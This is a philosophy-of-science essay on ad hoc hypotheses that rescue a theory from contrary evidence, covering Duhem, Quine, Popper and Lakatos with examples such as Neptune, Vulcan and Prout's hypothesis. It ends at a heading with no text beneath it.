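# Ad hoc rescue hypotheses that fit a wider worldview

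## Auxiliary hypotheses and what it means to rescue a theory

In the philosophy of science, an ad hoc hypothesis is one added to a theory to deal with a particular piece of evidence against it. "Ad hoc" is Latin for "for this". Scientists often use the term as a complaint, because the addition looks like an excuse and a theory that needs many excuses is probably in trouble. Yet scientists add hypotheses to troubled theories all the time, and some of these have turned out to be true. Philosophers have argued, most intensely between the 1960s and the 1980s, over what separates the good additions from the bad ones. People usually draw on what they already believe when they invent such hypotheses, whether about gravity, God or the honesty of governments, and they may not see an addition that fits those beliefs as an excuse.

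### Why nobody can test a hypothesis alone

Suppose a woman starts taking a medicine that she believes is safe, and the next morning she has a rash. (The case is adapted from Wilcox (2023), *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*.) Her main hypothesis, the claim she would like to keep, is that the medicine is safe. To predict from this that she won't get a rash, she must also assume that nothing else will give her one, for instance that she isn't allergic to anything in her dinner and that the pharmacist put the right pills in the box. Philosophers call these further assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. The rash is an anomaly, an observation that conflicts with what the main hypothesis and its auxiliaries together led her to expect. If she now decides that her dinner caused the rash, she rescues the main hypothesis by changing an auxiliary so that the anomaly no longer counts against the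 medicine.

Suppose a main hypothesis H and all its auxiliary hypotheses A together imply an observation O. If O does not occur, then H and A are not both true, but this does not show which of them is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics at the start of the twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take apart a stopped watch and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body.

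Duhem thought that some choices are better than others and that "good sense" guides them, a judgement that goes beyond logic and that people do not all reach at the same time. For years, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles by adding corrections and accessory hypotheses. He gave up only when Léon Foucault showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the reverse of what the theory implied. Biot could logically have gone on, but Duhem thought that doing so would have been unreasonable.

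The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, defended a stronger version, in which people test the whole of science against experience. A person can then hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, if necessary by pleading hallucination or revising the laws of logic. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, finds this implausible, because astronomers working out a planet's orbit in the 1840s relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. Quine later regretted the wording and spoke of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable, though Verhaegh, in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, argues that only the emphasis had changed.

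Two objections help show how little follows from the claim that logic leaves the choice open. Elliott Sober pointed out that scientists try to choose auxiliaries they already have good reason to think true, so a failed prediction does not put every assumption at equal risk. Verhaegh fairly answers that Quine was talking about logic and never denied that there are reasonable ways to choose. Adolf Grünbaum raised a harder objection. A defender can keep H only if there is another set of auxiliaries, A′, that together with H implies what actually happened, and logic does not guarantee that there is one. A person can always keep the sentence "buttermilk is toxic" by using "buttermilk" to mean arsenic, but that abandons the original claim. In a 1962 letter Quine conceded that the thesis was probably trivial. Duhem's modern editors report a similar verdict from Larry Laudan, for whom such theses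 are either true and harmless or dramatic and false. The bare possibility of a rescue therefore establishes little, since the defender still has to find a suitable auxiliary, and other people can then ask how good it is.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The standard illustration involves one astronomer, Urbain Le Verrier, who twice tried the same kind of rescue.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier observers had recorded it seventeen times and taken it for a star, and astronomers could not find an orbit that fitted both these records and the new ones. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations people tried. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of the planet's motion, blamed the old observations, but soon the new ones disagreed with the tables as well. Others suggested that a comet had struck Uranus, that the planet was moving through a resisting medium,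 or that it had a massive moon, but none of these matched the data. The remaining possibilities were that Newton's law of gravity did not hold exactly so far from the Sun, or that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course.

Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law. In a paper of 1 June 1846 he rejected the rival explanations and worked backwards from the irregularities to the position of the planet that would cause them, allowing an error of about ten degrees. In a further paper of 31 August he refined the position and added that a good telescope should show the planet as a disc. His letter to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory arrived on 23 September. That night Galle and a younger assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the stars in the region with a new chart and found one that was not on it. By the next night it had moved. The planet, later named Neptune, lay about one degree from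 the predicted place. The English mathematician John Couch Adams had made similar calculations, but he did not publish them before the discovery and they played no part in it.

The other anomaly concerned Mercury, which Le Verrier knew well. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar 2017) recounts that in 1845 his tables predicted a contact in Mercury's transit of the Sun to within 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables were off by 77. But Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, moves forward slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The modern figure for the excess is about 43 seconds of arc per century, less than an eightieth of a degree. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit, or perhaps a group of small ones. The planet came to be called Vulcan. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's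 perihelion* (2022) gives its proposed mass as about one seventeenth of Mercury's and its proposed distance from the Sun as 0.14 of the Earth's.

Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, often during eclipses, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare. *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013) describes the first photographic attempt, which Charles Perrine made in Sumatra in May 1901. Perrine concluded that there were probably no bodies of any size close to the Sun and that the cause of Mercury's motion "must be sought elsewhere". In 1898, Simon Newcomb had put the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, with an uncertainty of 2.09. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915 as a replacement for Newton's theory of gravity, explains the advance and yields a figure of 42.89. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis*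 (2019) notes that Mercury's anomaly led to new physics, whereas a similar problem with Uranus had led to the discovery of a planet.

Gillies thinks the two cases vindicate Duhem, because the anomalies looked very much alike, yet astronomers removed one by changing an auxiliary hypothesis and the other by changing the main theory. But in a wartime booklet of 1915, full of abuse of German science, Duhem himself rejected relativity because it offended common sense. His own analysis allowed for such a change in a fundamental theory, but what he took to be good sense ruled it out. This suggests that a person's good sense may depend a lot on the beliefs they start with.

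### Two senses of "ad hoc", and motive against merit

Whether Vulcan and Neptune were ad hoc hypotheses depends partly on what "ad hoc" means. In the neutral sense, a hypothesis is ad hoc if someone introduced it to deal with a particular anomaly, whether or not it is a good hypothesis. This is close to ordinary usage. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, points out that nobody thinks worse of an ad hoc committee for having a single purpose. In the critical sense, calling a hypothesis ad hoc means that it is defective. Philosophers disagree about which sense to use. Malcolm Forster and Sober reserve the term for bad revisions, and Wilcox does much the same, while noting that several other writers on probability use it neutrally. Karl Popper, who did most to make ad hocness a serious charge, used the term in both senses.

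The two senses are easy to run together because the neutral one concerns a motive and the critical one a merit. To learn that a defender brought in an auxiliary only to save a theory is to learn why the defender wanted it, and Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, objects that this leaves out the thing a philosopher should be after, namely why anyone ought to avoid such a hypothesis. Le Verrier's two planets make the objection vivid. The same man proposed both, by the same method and for the same purpose, which was to bring a planet's motion back into line with Newton's theory. If the purpose were the defect, Neptune would share it with Vulcan. (Whether Neptune was ever ad hoc in the critical sense, even before Galle saw it, is a matter of dispute.)

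Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, goes further and doubts that the label "ad hoc" is useful. He argues that many hypotheses condemned as ad hoc are unacceptable for a more familiar reason, such as circularity. If the woman with the rash blames "whatever it was, other than the medicine, that caused it", she has explained nothing, and we can see that without asking why she said it. Bamford also defends Le Verrier's choice on its merits. Astronomers knew so little about the region beyond Uranus that they had only assumed, for convenience, that it held no other planet, so it was sensible to doubt that assumption before doubting the law of gravity.

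A more dismissive view holds that the critical sense of "ad hoc" has no stable content. Gerald Holton collected the adjectives that scientists apply to such hypotheses and found "natural" and "elegant" for the ones they accept, "contrived" and "ugly" for the ones they reject. *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2022) concludes that the judgement comes down to individual aesthetic taste, and adds that a term is meaningless if later data can turn an ad hoc hypothesis into one that is not. The second argument seems weaker. Why somebody proposed a hypothesis is a historical fact that no later discovery alters, though its plausibility can change with the evidence, as any hypothesis's can. The disagreement among scientists is harder to explain away, and plausibly arises because they bring different beliefs to the judgement.

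### Rescues that fit what someone already believes

In a variation on the example, the woman gets her pills from a healer, and her community believes that illness is a store of poisons in the body, which a good remedy often drives out through the skin. When the rash appears, she says that the poisons are leaving. Her doctor thinks this is an excuse. She disagrees, because she believed in the poisons long before she had a rash, and so does everybody she trusts. Her explanation is credible to her because it belongs to a worldview, a large and connected body of background beliefs. Is it still ad hoc in the critical sense? The same question arises in science. Le Verrier's confidence in an unseen planet also came from a worldview, the Newtonian one, in which every mass pulls on every other and a deviation in an orbit is the sign of something pulling.

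An auxiliary hypothesis can fit a person's background beliefs more or less closely. In the example of the ordinary medicine, the auxiliary is the suspicion that something at dinner caused the woman's rash. If she has no known allergies and no idea what was in the food, the suspicion is merely compatible with her beliefs, which neither rule it out nor support it. If she ate prawns, and prawns have given her a rash most times she has eaten them, her beliefs make the suspicion likely. If she is certain that prawns always give her a rash and that she ate some, her beliefs entail that dinner would give her one.

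The differences matter because a defender who has shown only that an auxiliary is compatible with accepted beliefs may talk as if those beliefs supported it. Entailment is odd because, if the woman had thought through what she already believed about prawns, she would have expected the rash when she went to bed, and it would never have been an anomaly for her. Most rescues that appeal to a worldview fall somewhere between mere compatibility and entailment, and it is often unclear where.

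On some accounts, a hypothesis added to rescue a theory is not ad hoc if it fits accepted beliefs. Others require predictions or evidence beyond the anomaly, however well the hypothesis fits what its defenders already think. On probabilistic accounts, ad hocness is a matter of degree and depends on how much credibility the fit adds and how much the extra hypothesis takes away.

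## Popper on testable content

In 1919 Karl Popper was a student in Vienna, and many of his friends admired Karl Marx, Sigmund Freud or Alfred Adler and thought that nearly everything they saw confirmed these thinkers' theories. Popper (1962) recalls in *Conjectures and Refutations* that a Marxist could not open a newspaper without finding evidence for the Marxist view of history in the news, in how the paper presented it and even in what it left out. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the Sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the Sun should appear shifted slightly outwards. Astronomers could photograph those stars during an eclipse and again at night, and if the photographs had shown no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift in 1919.

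Popper concluded that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. A theory that no conceivable event could refute is not scientific, and he put psychoanalysis in this class. But a theory can also start out testable and lose its scientific standing. Its admirers can always save it from refutation by adding an auxiliary hypothesis ad hoc, destroying "or at least lowering" its scientific status. He thought that this had happened to Marxism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Marxists had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself, first in the most developed economies. When it did not, they could blame counter-revolutionaries without saying which counter-revolutionary actions had made the difference or what people should now expect to happen.

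### Four ways to save any theory

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, accepted Duhem's point that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false. He then imagined an opponent who goes further, a conventionalist who believes that the laws of nature are conventions chosen for their simplicity and that no observation can refute them. When an experiment contradicts a theory, the conventionalist can keep the theory in four ways. One is to add an ad hoc hypothesis. Another is to change a definition. If a sample of lead melts at the wrong temperature, the conventionalist can say that it was never lead, since melting at the right temperature is part of what "lead" means. A third is to distrust the experimenter, who may be careless or lying. Finally, the conventionalist can blame the theoretician and say that a cleverer one will some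 day derive the result from the theory.

Popper called these moves conventionalist stratagems. He conceded that the conventionalist's position is consistent, and that the logical form of a set of statements doesn't show whether it is a scientific theory or a set of disguised definitions. That depends on what people do when evidence counts against it. He therefore proposed never saving a theory by such means. His rules also required anyone who changes a definition to treat the result as a new theory and test it afresh. Scientists could reject a repeatable experiment only on the basis of counter-experiments, and they could ignore promises that a derivation will be found later.

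Popper held that scientists should accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the system they add it to more testable. His example of an acceptable one was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. His example of an unacceptable one, the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, turned out to be testable, as Adolf Grünbaum pointed out. Popper allowed an exception for small excuses, such as blaming error for a strange reading that nobody can repeat. Such an excuse has no new consequences, but he thought it harmless because a few stray observations do not refute a theory anyway. He counted a theory as refuted only when someone had found a repeatable effect that contradicts it.

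### What a theory forbids before and after a patch

A theory forbids an observation if the two cannot both be right. The testable content of a theory is the set of possible observations it forbids, whether or not they ever occur. Popper called these observations its potential falsifiers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of the law of conservation of energy, which forbids perpetual motion machines. One theory has more testable content than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and something else as well. In Bamford's example, "all penguins have light fronts and dark backs" has more content than "all penguins have light fronts", because a penguin with a light back would refute only the longer claim.

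The example of the woman who woke up with a rash shows how this applies to a rescue. Suppose that on any given evening she might take her pills, eat prawns, do both or do neither. At first she believes that the pills are safe and that nothing else gives her a rash. Then she gets a rash after an evening of pills and prawns.

She could patch her belief in two ways, both of which hold that the pills are safe. On the prawn patch, prawns always give her a rash and nothing else does. On the poison patch, which her healer prefers, a rash means that the poisons are leaving. They leave when they are ready, and may do so without causing a rash. The table lists what each patch rules out for the next morning.

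| Evening before | Original belief forbids | Prawn patch forbids | Poison patch forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills, no prawns | a rash | a rash | nothing |
| Pills and prawns | a rash | clear skin | nothing |
| Prawns, no pills | a rash | clear skin | nothing |
| Neither | a rash | a rash | nothing |

Both patches fit the rash she had, as any rescue must. But the prawn patch also rules out clear skin after prawns, which her original belief allowed. She can test this by eating prawns on an evening when she takes no pills. The poison patch fits the rash only because it would fit any outcome.

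In later writings Popper asked for independent tests, which test an auxiliary hypothesis on something other than the anomaly it was introduced to explain. Bamford quotes Popper's example of a man who says the sea is rough because the god Neptune is angry and, when asked how he knows, points to the rough sea. The prawn patch has an independent test, unlike the poison patch.

Popper noticed that anybody can make a hypothesis testable by attaching an unrelated prediction to it. "The poisons are leaving, and it will snow on Friday" forbids a Friday without snow. He therefore also required that a new theory pass some of its new tests. That does not seem to be enough because, as Bamford points out, people would still call such a combination ad hoc if it did snow. Adding up everything the combination forbids does not reveal that the snow has nothing to do with the poisons.

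Popper thought that ad hocness comes in degrees, and Schindler reports that he took more testable hypotheses to be less ad hoc. Bamford objects that a hypothesis either has an independent test or does not, so lacking one cannot come in degrees. This is right, but hypotheses with independent tests can still differ in how much they rule out. If the woman said that prawns give her a rash only when she is tired, her patch would rule out clear skin on fewer mornings, and it would be natural to call it a bit more of an excuse.

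### Why fit does not count

Popper's test compares what the woman's view forbade before the patch with what it forbids afterwards. The test does not depend on her wider beliefs about the world, so her doctor and her healer ought to get the same answer. The poison patch fits her worldview much better than the prawn patch does, and perhaps nobody in her community has ever heard of a shellfish allergy, but the poison patch still forbids nothing. Popper quotes the chemist Joseph Black, who wrote that a suitable adjustment of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena, and that this "will please the imagination but does not advance our knowledge".

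The same worldview could also yield a testable patch. If the healer said that the poisons always leave within a week of the first pill and never come back, a rash in the third week would prove him wrong. This version fits the community's beliefs about as well as the old one, but it commits him to more.

Popper also had reasons to be wary of fit. According to *Conjectures and Refutations*, a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people unaware of the theory would have expected to fail. So a patch gains little support from predicting only what everyone in the community expected anyway. Fit can also mislead people about which assumption to give up. Popper remarks that scientists tend to regard an assumption as innocuous when it agrees with their habits of thought, and that changing such an assumption may be the decisive step, as it was when Einstein revised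 the idea of simultaneity.

Popper thought that worldviews could be useful to science. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers of his time, held that a claim has meaning only if somebody could in principle verify it. Popper meant his criterion to separate science from other things, and he thought much of what falls outside science is meaningful and even important. He believed that nearly all scientific theories come from myths. For example, he saw an anticipation of Einstein's four-dimensional universe in the Greek philosopher Parmenides' teaching that the universe is an unchanging block in which nothing ever happens. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds his example of Copernicus, whose Sun-centred system made no new testable predictions at first and became scientific, by Popper's standard, when later astronomers found ways to test it.

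Popper discussed the theory that the Moon causes the tides, which grew out of astrologers' belief that heavenly bodies influence events on Earth. The theory was basically right, but Galileo rejected it, and Popper had no doubt that he did so because it came from astrology, which he distrusted. Newton also seems to have been reluctant to adopt it. On Popper's account, people may take their hypotheses from any worldview, but they should not count the source for or against them.

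### The bread that did not nourish

The best-known objection to Popper's rule grew out of an example meant to illustrate it. The philosopher Alan Chalmers, whom Bamford quotes at length, considers the belief that bread nourishes. People in a French village grew wheat and baked bread in the normal way, but most who ate it became seriously ill and many died. Someone could save the belief by saying that all bread nourishes except that batch. Chalmers calls this ad hoc because eating any bread tests the original claim, but eating bread from the bad batch does not test the revised claim, which therefore rules out less.

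Bamford replies that nobody would accept the patched claim without also accepting that the bad batch did not nourish. Together, the two claims are no less testable than the old belief, and they are closer to the truth because they differ from it only about that batch and are right about it. Schindler, who describes the exception as bread from a region of France, also finds it implausible that the patch reduces testability. That version might even be independently testable, because if bread from the region never nourishes, next year's bread should be bad too.

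Chalmers could object that the rule, as worded, requires testability to increase, and here it has at best stayed the same. But that objection would also rule out good rescues. To find Neptune, astronomers raised by one the number of planets they assumed noticeably disturb Uranus, and Bamford argues that the new assumption has no more content than the old one.

Grünbaum had a more general argument, which Worrall (2003) sets out in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*. When a defender replaces one auxiliary with another that contradicts it, the old and new systems contradict each other, so neither can have all the other's content plus more. The table above gives an example. The original belief forbade a rash after prawns and the prawn patch does not, so the prawn patch does not have more content in Popper's sense, even though it is obviously the better of the two patches. Worrall thinks nothing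 can save Popper's own definitions from this argument, but he is reluctant to give up the idea behind them.

The part of Popper's account worth keeping is probably the demand for an independent test. The patched theory must forbid something that the old one allowed, apart from the non-occurrence of the anomaly itself, even if it forbids less in total. Chalmers's patch fails because it only exempts bread baked in a certain village on a certain day from the rule that bread nourishes. Ergot, a disease of the grain, caused the deaths. Blaming ergot also makes an exception to the rule, but it implies that infected grain from other places will make people ill and that clean grain from the same village will not. Bamford explains the difference by causes. The place and date of baking have nothing to do with whether bread nourishes, and people who accepted Chalmers's patch would go on eating infected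 bread elsewhere.

Bamford's other example shows that good science often makes exceptions. In the 1670s Robert Hooke announced that the stretch of a springy body is proportional to the force on it. Others later found that materials stop obeying this law beyond a certain stress, and that a part that has carried a load safely for years may suddenly break from fatigue. Each discovery reduced what the law forbids but added to what engineers knew.

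### Tests that nobody can carry out yet

Grünbaum also pointed out that an auxiliary with no known test may acquire one later, when scientists have better instruments or learn more about the consequences of their theories. Popper himself gave an example. In beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, energy seemed to disappear. Pauli kept the law of conservation of energy by supposing that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried the energy away. According to Popper, whose account Bamford quotes, Pauli knew quite well that this hypothesis was ad hoc and at first had no hope that anyone would find independent evidence for it. New methods later made tests possible, and physicists found the neutrino. Popper said that the hypothesis was no longer ad hoc, and he warned against "too severe an edict" on ad hoc hypotheses.

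This is sensible, but it changes the test. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) insists that falsifiability is purely logical. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation report would contradict it. By that definition, the neutrino hypothesis was testable from the start. It was ad hoc only if "testable" means something like "testable with the methods we have now". Bamford accuses Popper of slipping from one meaning to the other, and argues that on the logical meaning almost nothing is ad hoc, because nearly every hypothesis implies something besides the anomaly.

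The practical meaning seems to me more useful to a working scientist than the logical one, but it implies that a hypothesis can be ad hoc at one date and not at another.

 

Physicists who called the neutrino ad hoc in its early years were right, but this would have been a poor reason to drop it. Pauli's hypothesis implied that there was something to detect. A believer in the healer's poisons may say that the poisons too are only waiting for a test, but the rescue hypothesis about poisons does not imply that anyone will ever observe one thing rather than another.

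### Untestable does not mean false

Popper thought an untestable hypothesis could still be true. He wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* that pseudo-science may happen to stumble on the truth, and in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that a theory can be false and still scientific, as Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is. Whether poisons leave the body through the skin, for example, does not depend on whether anybody can check. A defender of a rescue hypothesis can therefore admit that it is not science and still believe it.

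Galileo met a rescue of this kind after he saw mountains and craters on the Moon through his telescope. Followers of Aristotle held that heavenly bodies are perfect spheres, and one of them, Lodovico delle Colombe, proposed that a transparent crystal covers the mountains and fills the craters, making the Moon a smooth sphere. In the version that Bamford quotes from Chalmers, Galileo said he would accept the invisible substance if he could pile it on top of the mountains, making them many times higher than they looked. This did not prove Colombe wrong, but Galileo's observations fit a smooth layer of crystal and crystal mountains equally well, so they were not evidence for either.

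An Aristotelian could answer that Colombe's smooth crystal layer was still the better hypothesis because it fitted what educated people believed about the heavens. Bamford grants that the crystal becomes less improbable if Aristotle's belief in a spherical Moon carries some weight, but he adds that this belief rested only on how sharp the crescent Moon looks to the naked eye. If so, the belief could make the crystal only very slightly more credible.

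Popper could not have argued this way, because he denied that evidence ever makes a theory likely to be true and thought that the more a theory forbids, the less probable it is. His account therefore gives no grounds for believing one untestable rescue more than another. The woman deciding whether to believe in the poisons learns from it only that neither a rash nor a morning without one will ever be evidence for them.

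## Lakatos's three senses of ad hoc

Popper compared a theory just before a rescue with the same theory just after it. Imre Lakatos, his colleague at the London School of Economics, thought we should judge a long series of changes together. Motterlini (2002), in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, uses Lakatos's unpublished notes to trace this idea back to his work on mathematics. When somebody finds a counterexample to a conjecture that seemed to have a proof, mathematicians must decide which step of the proof to blame. Lakatos noticed that this is much like the problem Duhem described for physicists.

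### Research programmes

Lakatos called such a series a research programme in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. The essay's main example is Newton's physics.

A programme's hard core is the set of claims that its supporters have decided not to give up. For Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. The core is surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, for instance about how many planets there are and how the air bends starlight. When a prediction fails, supporters blame something in the belt. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic, where "heuristic" means a guide to research. Newton followed this rule himself. In 1694 he visited John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, some of whose data contradicted Newton's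 theory of the Moon. Newton told him to reinterpret the data and explained exactly how.

The positive heuristic is a rough plan, made largely in advance, for improving the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed Sun. This broke his own third law, under which the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, gave the Sun and planets a size, let them spin and wobble, and finally let the planets pull on one another. No anomaly prompted the early changes. Lakatos thought Newton must have known his first models were false, and roughly what he would replace them with.

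In Lakatos's terms, a change makes theoretical progress if the new version of the theory predicts a novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. It makes empirical progress if someone then confirms some of these predictions. A programme is progressive if every change predicts something new and if a new prediction succeeds at least now and then. Otherwise it is degenerating. A programme can therefore be progressive despite a long run of failed predictions. Lakatos agreed with Popper that some stubbornness is useful, because scientists who gave up a theory at the first sign of trouble would never find out what it could do.

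### The three senses

Lakatos distinguished three complaints people may be making when they call a change ad hoc. His colleague Elie Zahar restated them slightly differently in a 1973 paper, which Votsis quotes.

| Label | Lakatos | Zahar |
|---|---|---|
| ad hoc₁ | The new theory predicts no novel facts | It has no novel consequences compared with its predecessor |
| ad hoc₂ | It predicts novel facts, but none of these predictions succeeds | Nobody has actually verified any of its novel predictions |
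| ad hoc₃ | It escapes both complaints above, but the change does not follow the programme's positive heuristic | The change to the auxiliary hypotheses does not accord with the spirit of the programme's heuristic |

Lakatos said that ad hoc₂ theories had "completely failed", which suggests that they had been tested. An untested hypothesis is ad hoc₂ on Zahar's wording, but probably not on Lakatos's. Zahar's version also allows one change to be ad hoc in several senses at once.

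Lakatos gave an example of each. Galileo's theory that the natural motion of objects on Earth is circular was ad hoc₁, because it ruled out nothing beyond what the theories he wanted to improve on already ruled out. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average. Their theory was ad hoc₂, because experiments refuted all its new predictions. Max Planck's 1900 formula for the radiation of hot bodies was ad hoc₃, because it agreed with the measurements but Planck at first had no theory from which it followed.

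Lakatos required a change to follow the positive heuristic, which deals with a problem that Popper had left open. "The poisons are leaving, and it will snow on Friday" makes a new prediction, and that prediction may well come true. Lakatos called this the tacking paradox. He answered that a forecast of snow doesn't belong to any plan for studying illness.

Lakatos and Zahar also meant different things by "novel". For Lakatos, novelty depended on what people already knew, but he applied this test loosely. Johann Balmer had found a formula for the lines in hydrogen's spectrum long before Bohr's model of the atom implied it. Lakatos still counted Bohr's result as a new fact, because Bohr had predicted something about the energies of electrons, while Balmer had only described the lines. By that standard, a theory's defender could perhaps redescribe almost any old fact as a new one.

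Zahar instead counted a fact as novel for a theory if the scientist did not construct the theory to explain it. The advance of Mercury's perihelion, which astronomers had known about for decades, could then be a novel prediction of Einstein's theory, though John Earman and Clark Glymour have argued that Einstein did have it in mind. Votsis objects that two scientists might independently arrive at the same theory, one aiming to explain a certain fact and the other not, and the theory would then be both ad hoc and not ad hoc. This objection seems serious, because Zahar's criterion makes a theory's merit depend on a scientist's motive.

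### What fit with the programme does not answer

Showing that a rescue hypothesis fits the programme's general picture answers the complaint that it does not follow the positive heuristic, but the other two complaints may still be right.

The followers of René Descartes believed that the universe is a clockwork, in which things move only because other things push them. Newton's gravity seemed to act across empty space, so they supposed that some hidden mechanism of pushes produced it, and Newton himself tried to find one. The Cartesian worldview practically required this rescue. Lakatos nevertheless dismissed the Cartesians' efforts as a linguistic exercise, because they led to no new facts. If one of the mechanisms had successfully predicted something new, he would have counted the clockwork universe as good scientific metaphysics.

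A rescue can also fit its research programme, make new predictions and still turn out to be false. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's supporters replied that chemists had not yet managed to purify their samples, as the programme would lead one to suspect. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, describes how William Crookes turned this reply into definite new theories about separating substances in the 1880s, which were bold but turned out to be false.

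Lakatos thought Marxists and Freudians had the opposite problem from Crookes. They know in advance what sort of explanation they will give when something goes wrong, and their explanations are coherent, but they work out each one after the event and never use it to predict anything. The healer's explanation by poisons has the same fault, because everyone in the community knows what a rash means but nobody can predict when the next one will come.

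Lakatos also warned against letting a programme become a Weltanschauung, a worldview that sets the standard for what counts as an explanation. If fit with the programme were enough to justify a change to it, its supporters would be judging the programme by its own standards, and it would always pass.

### The planet that misbehaved

Lakatos imagined a physicist living before Einstein who uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet. The planet strays from that path.

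The physicist suggests that an unknown planet is pulling the observed one off course, and calculates the unknown planet's mass and orbit. This is fully in keeping with the Newtonian programme, and Le Verrier did the same for Uranus. The hypothesis also makes a new prediction, that a body will be at a certain place at a certain time. No existing telescope could show such a small body, so an astronomer gets a grant and takes three years to build a larger one. In the meantime the hypothesis is ad hoc₂ on Zahar's wording, because nobody has confirmed a new prediction, but it has not failed. It would no longer be ad hoc₂ if the new telescope showed the planet. The telescope shows no planet, so the hypothesis's one new prediction has failed, although it still fits the Newtonian picture as well as before.

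The physicist replies that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet. Saying only that something must be in the way would have been ad hoc₁, because it would fit Newton's physics but predict nothing except the empty view the astronomer already has. The physicist instead calculates the cloud's location and properties and asks for a satellite to look for it. This is again a new prediction, and finding dust in the right place would be a success for the programme even though the planet would still be out of sight. The satellite finds no dust.

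The physicist now says that a magnetic field in that region disturbed the satellite's instruments. This has little to do with gravity, but Newtonians had been correcting other people's observations since Flamsteed's day, and nothing in Newton's physics rules out such a field. A second satellite looks for the field and finds none. If it had found one, the revised theory would at last have had a confirmed new prediction and would no longer have been ad hoc₂. But the field would only have explained how the first satellite could have missed the dust. It would not have been evidence of dust or of a planet behind it, and the physicist would have needed a better instrument to look for them.

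At the end of Lakatos's story, either the physicist thinks of something else or everybody forgets the matter. Each change fit the Newtonian picture and predicted something new, but every prediction failed, so the changes form a degenerating series. Still, Newton's programme had so many successes elsewhere that its supporters had no good reason to abandon it because of one small planet.

Later in the same essay, Lakatos cited the story as an example of progress and said that each prediction "is in the end verified", although he had told it differently. In his 1968 version, the physicist's last excuse is that the theory behind the satellite's instruments is mistaken. Lakatos suggested that someone might confirm the correction, and he called the whole affair an outstanding success. The excuses are nearly the same in both versions. Whether a series of excuses succeeds depends on what astronomers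 find afterwards, which the physicist can't know when proposing them.

### How long may a programme degenerate?

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit, because a programme that looks degenerate may be about to recover. If its supporters can reasonably wait ten years for a success, it is hard to see why waiting eleven would be unreasonable.

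Lakatos did not set a limit. He held that degeneration is a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme only if a rival explains its past successes and goes on to predict more. This is why, in his view, Mercury's anomaly became a refutation of Newton only when Einstein explained it. Even a programme that has lost to a rival may recover, if its supporters develop a version that makes new predictions and some of these succeed. Lakatos anticipated the objection that his view permits anything, and he answered that programmes can be judged, but usually only decades later.

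History gives him some support, since any reasonable time limit would probably have been too short for Prout's supporters. By 1860 the chemist Jean Stas had concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. Half a century later, Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues realised that two kinds of atom may behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. The chlorine that chemists had weighed as pure was a mixture of such atoms. Prout's supporters had been right to blame the samples, though they had not guessed what was wrong with them.

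Pauli's neutrino hypothesis is a harder case. Popper thought it had at first no prospect of independent evidence. Lakatos pointed out that it implied a definite upper limit on the energies of electrons emitted in beta decay, which experiments supported by 1934. By his definitions, then, the hypothesis soon stopped being ad hoc, except perhaps in the third sense. Yet Lakatos was unsure whether the research that followed was progressive or degenerating between 1936 and 1950, and he found the verdict not quite clear even after that. Since he could not tell with decades of hindsight, a physicist in 1936 would have had little chance of judging whether the research was progressive.

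Lakatos later replied to Feyerabend that a person may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, as long as they admit how badly it is doing and how risky it is to stay. Feyerabend was right that this gives up the hope of telling anyone when to stop. But the reply still has some use, because it limits what those who stay can claim. The Newtonian who failed to find the planet, the dust cloud or the magnetic field may keep looking, but may not tell the people who pay for the satellites that the search is going well just because each new idea fits Newton's physics.

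### Which changes belong to the programme?

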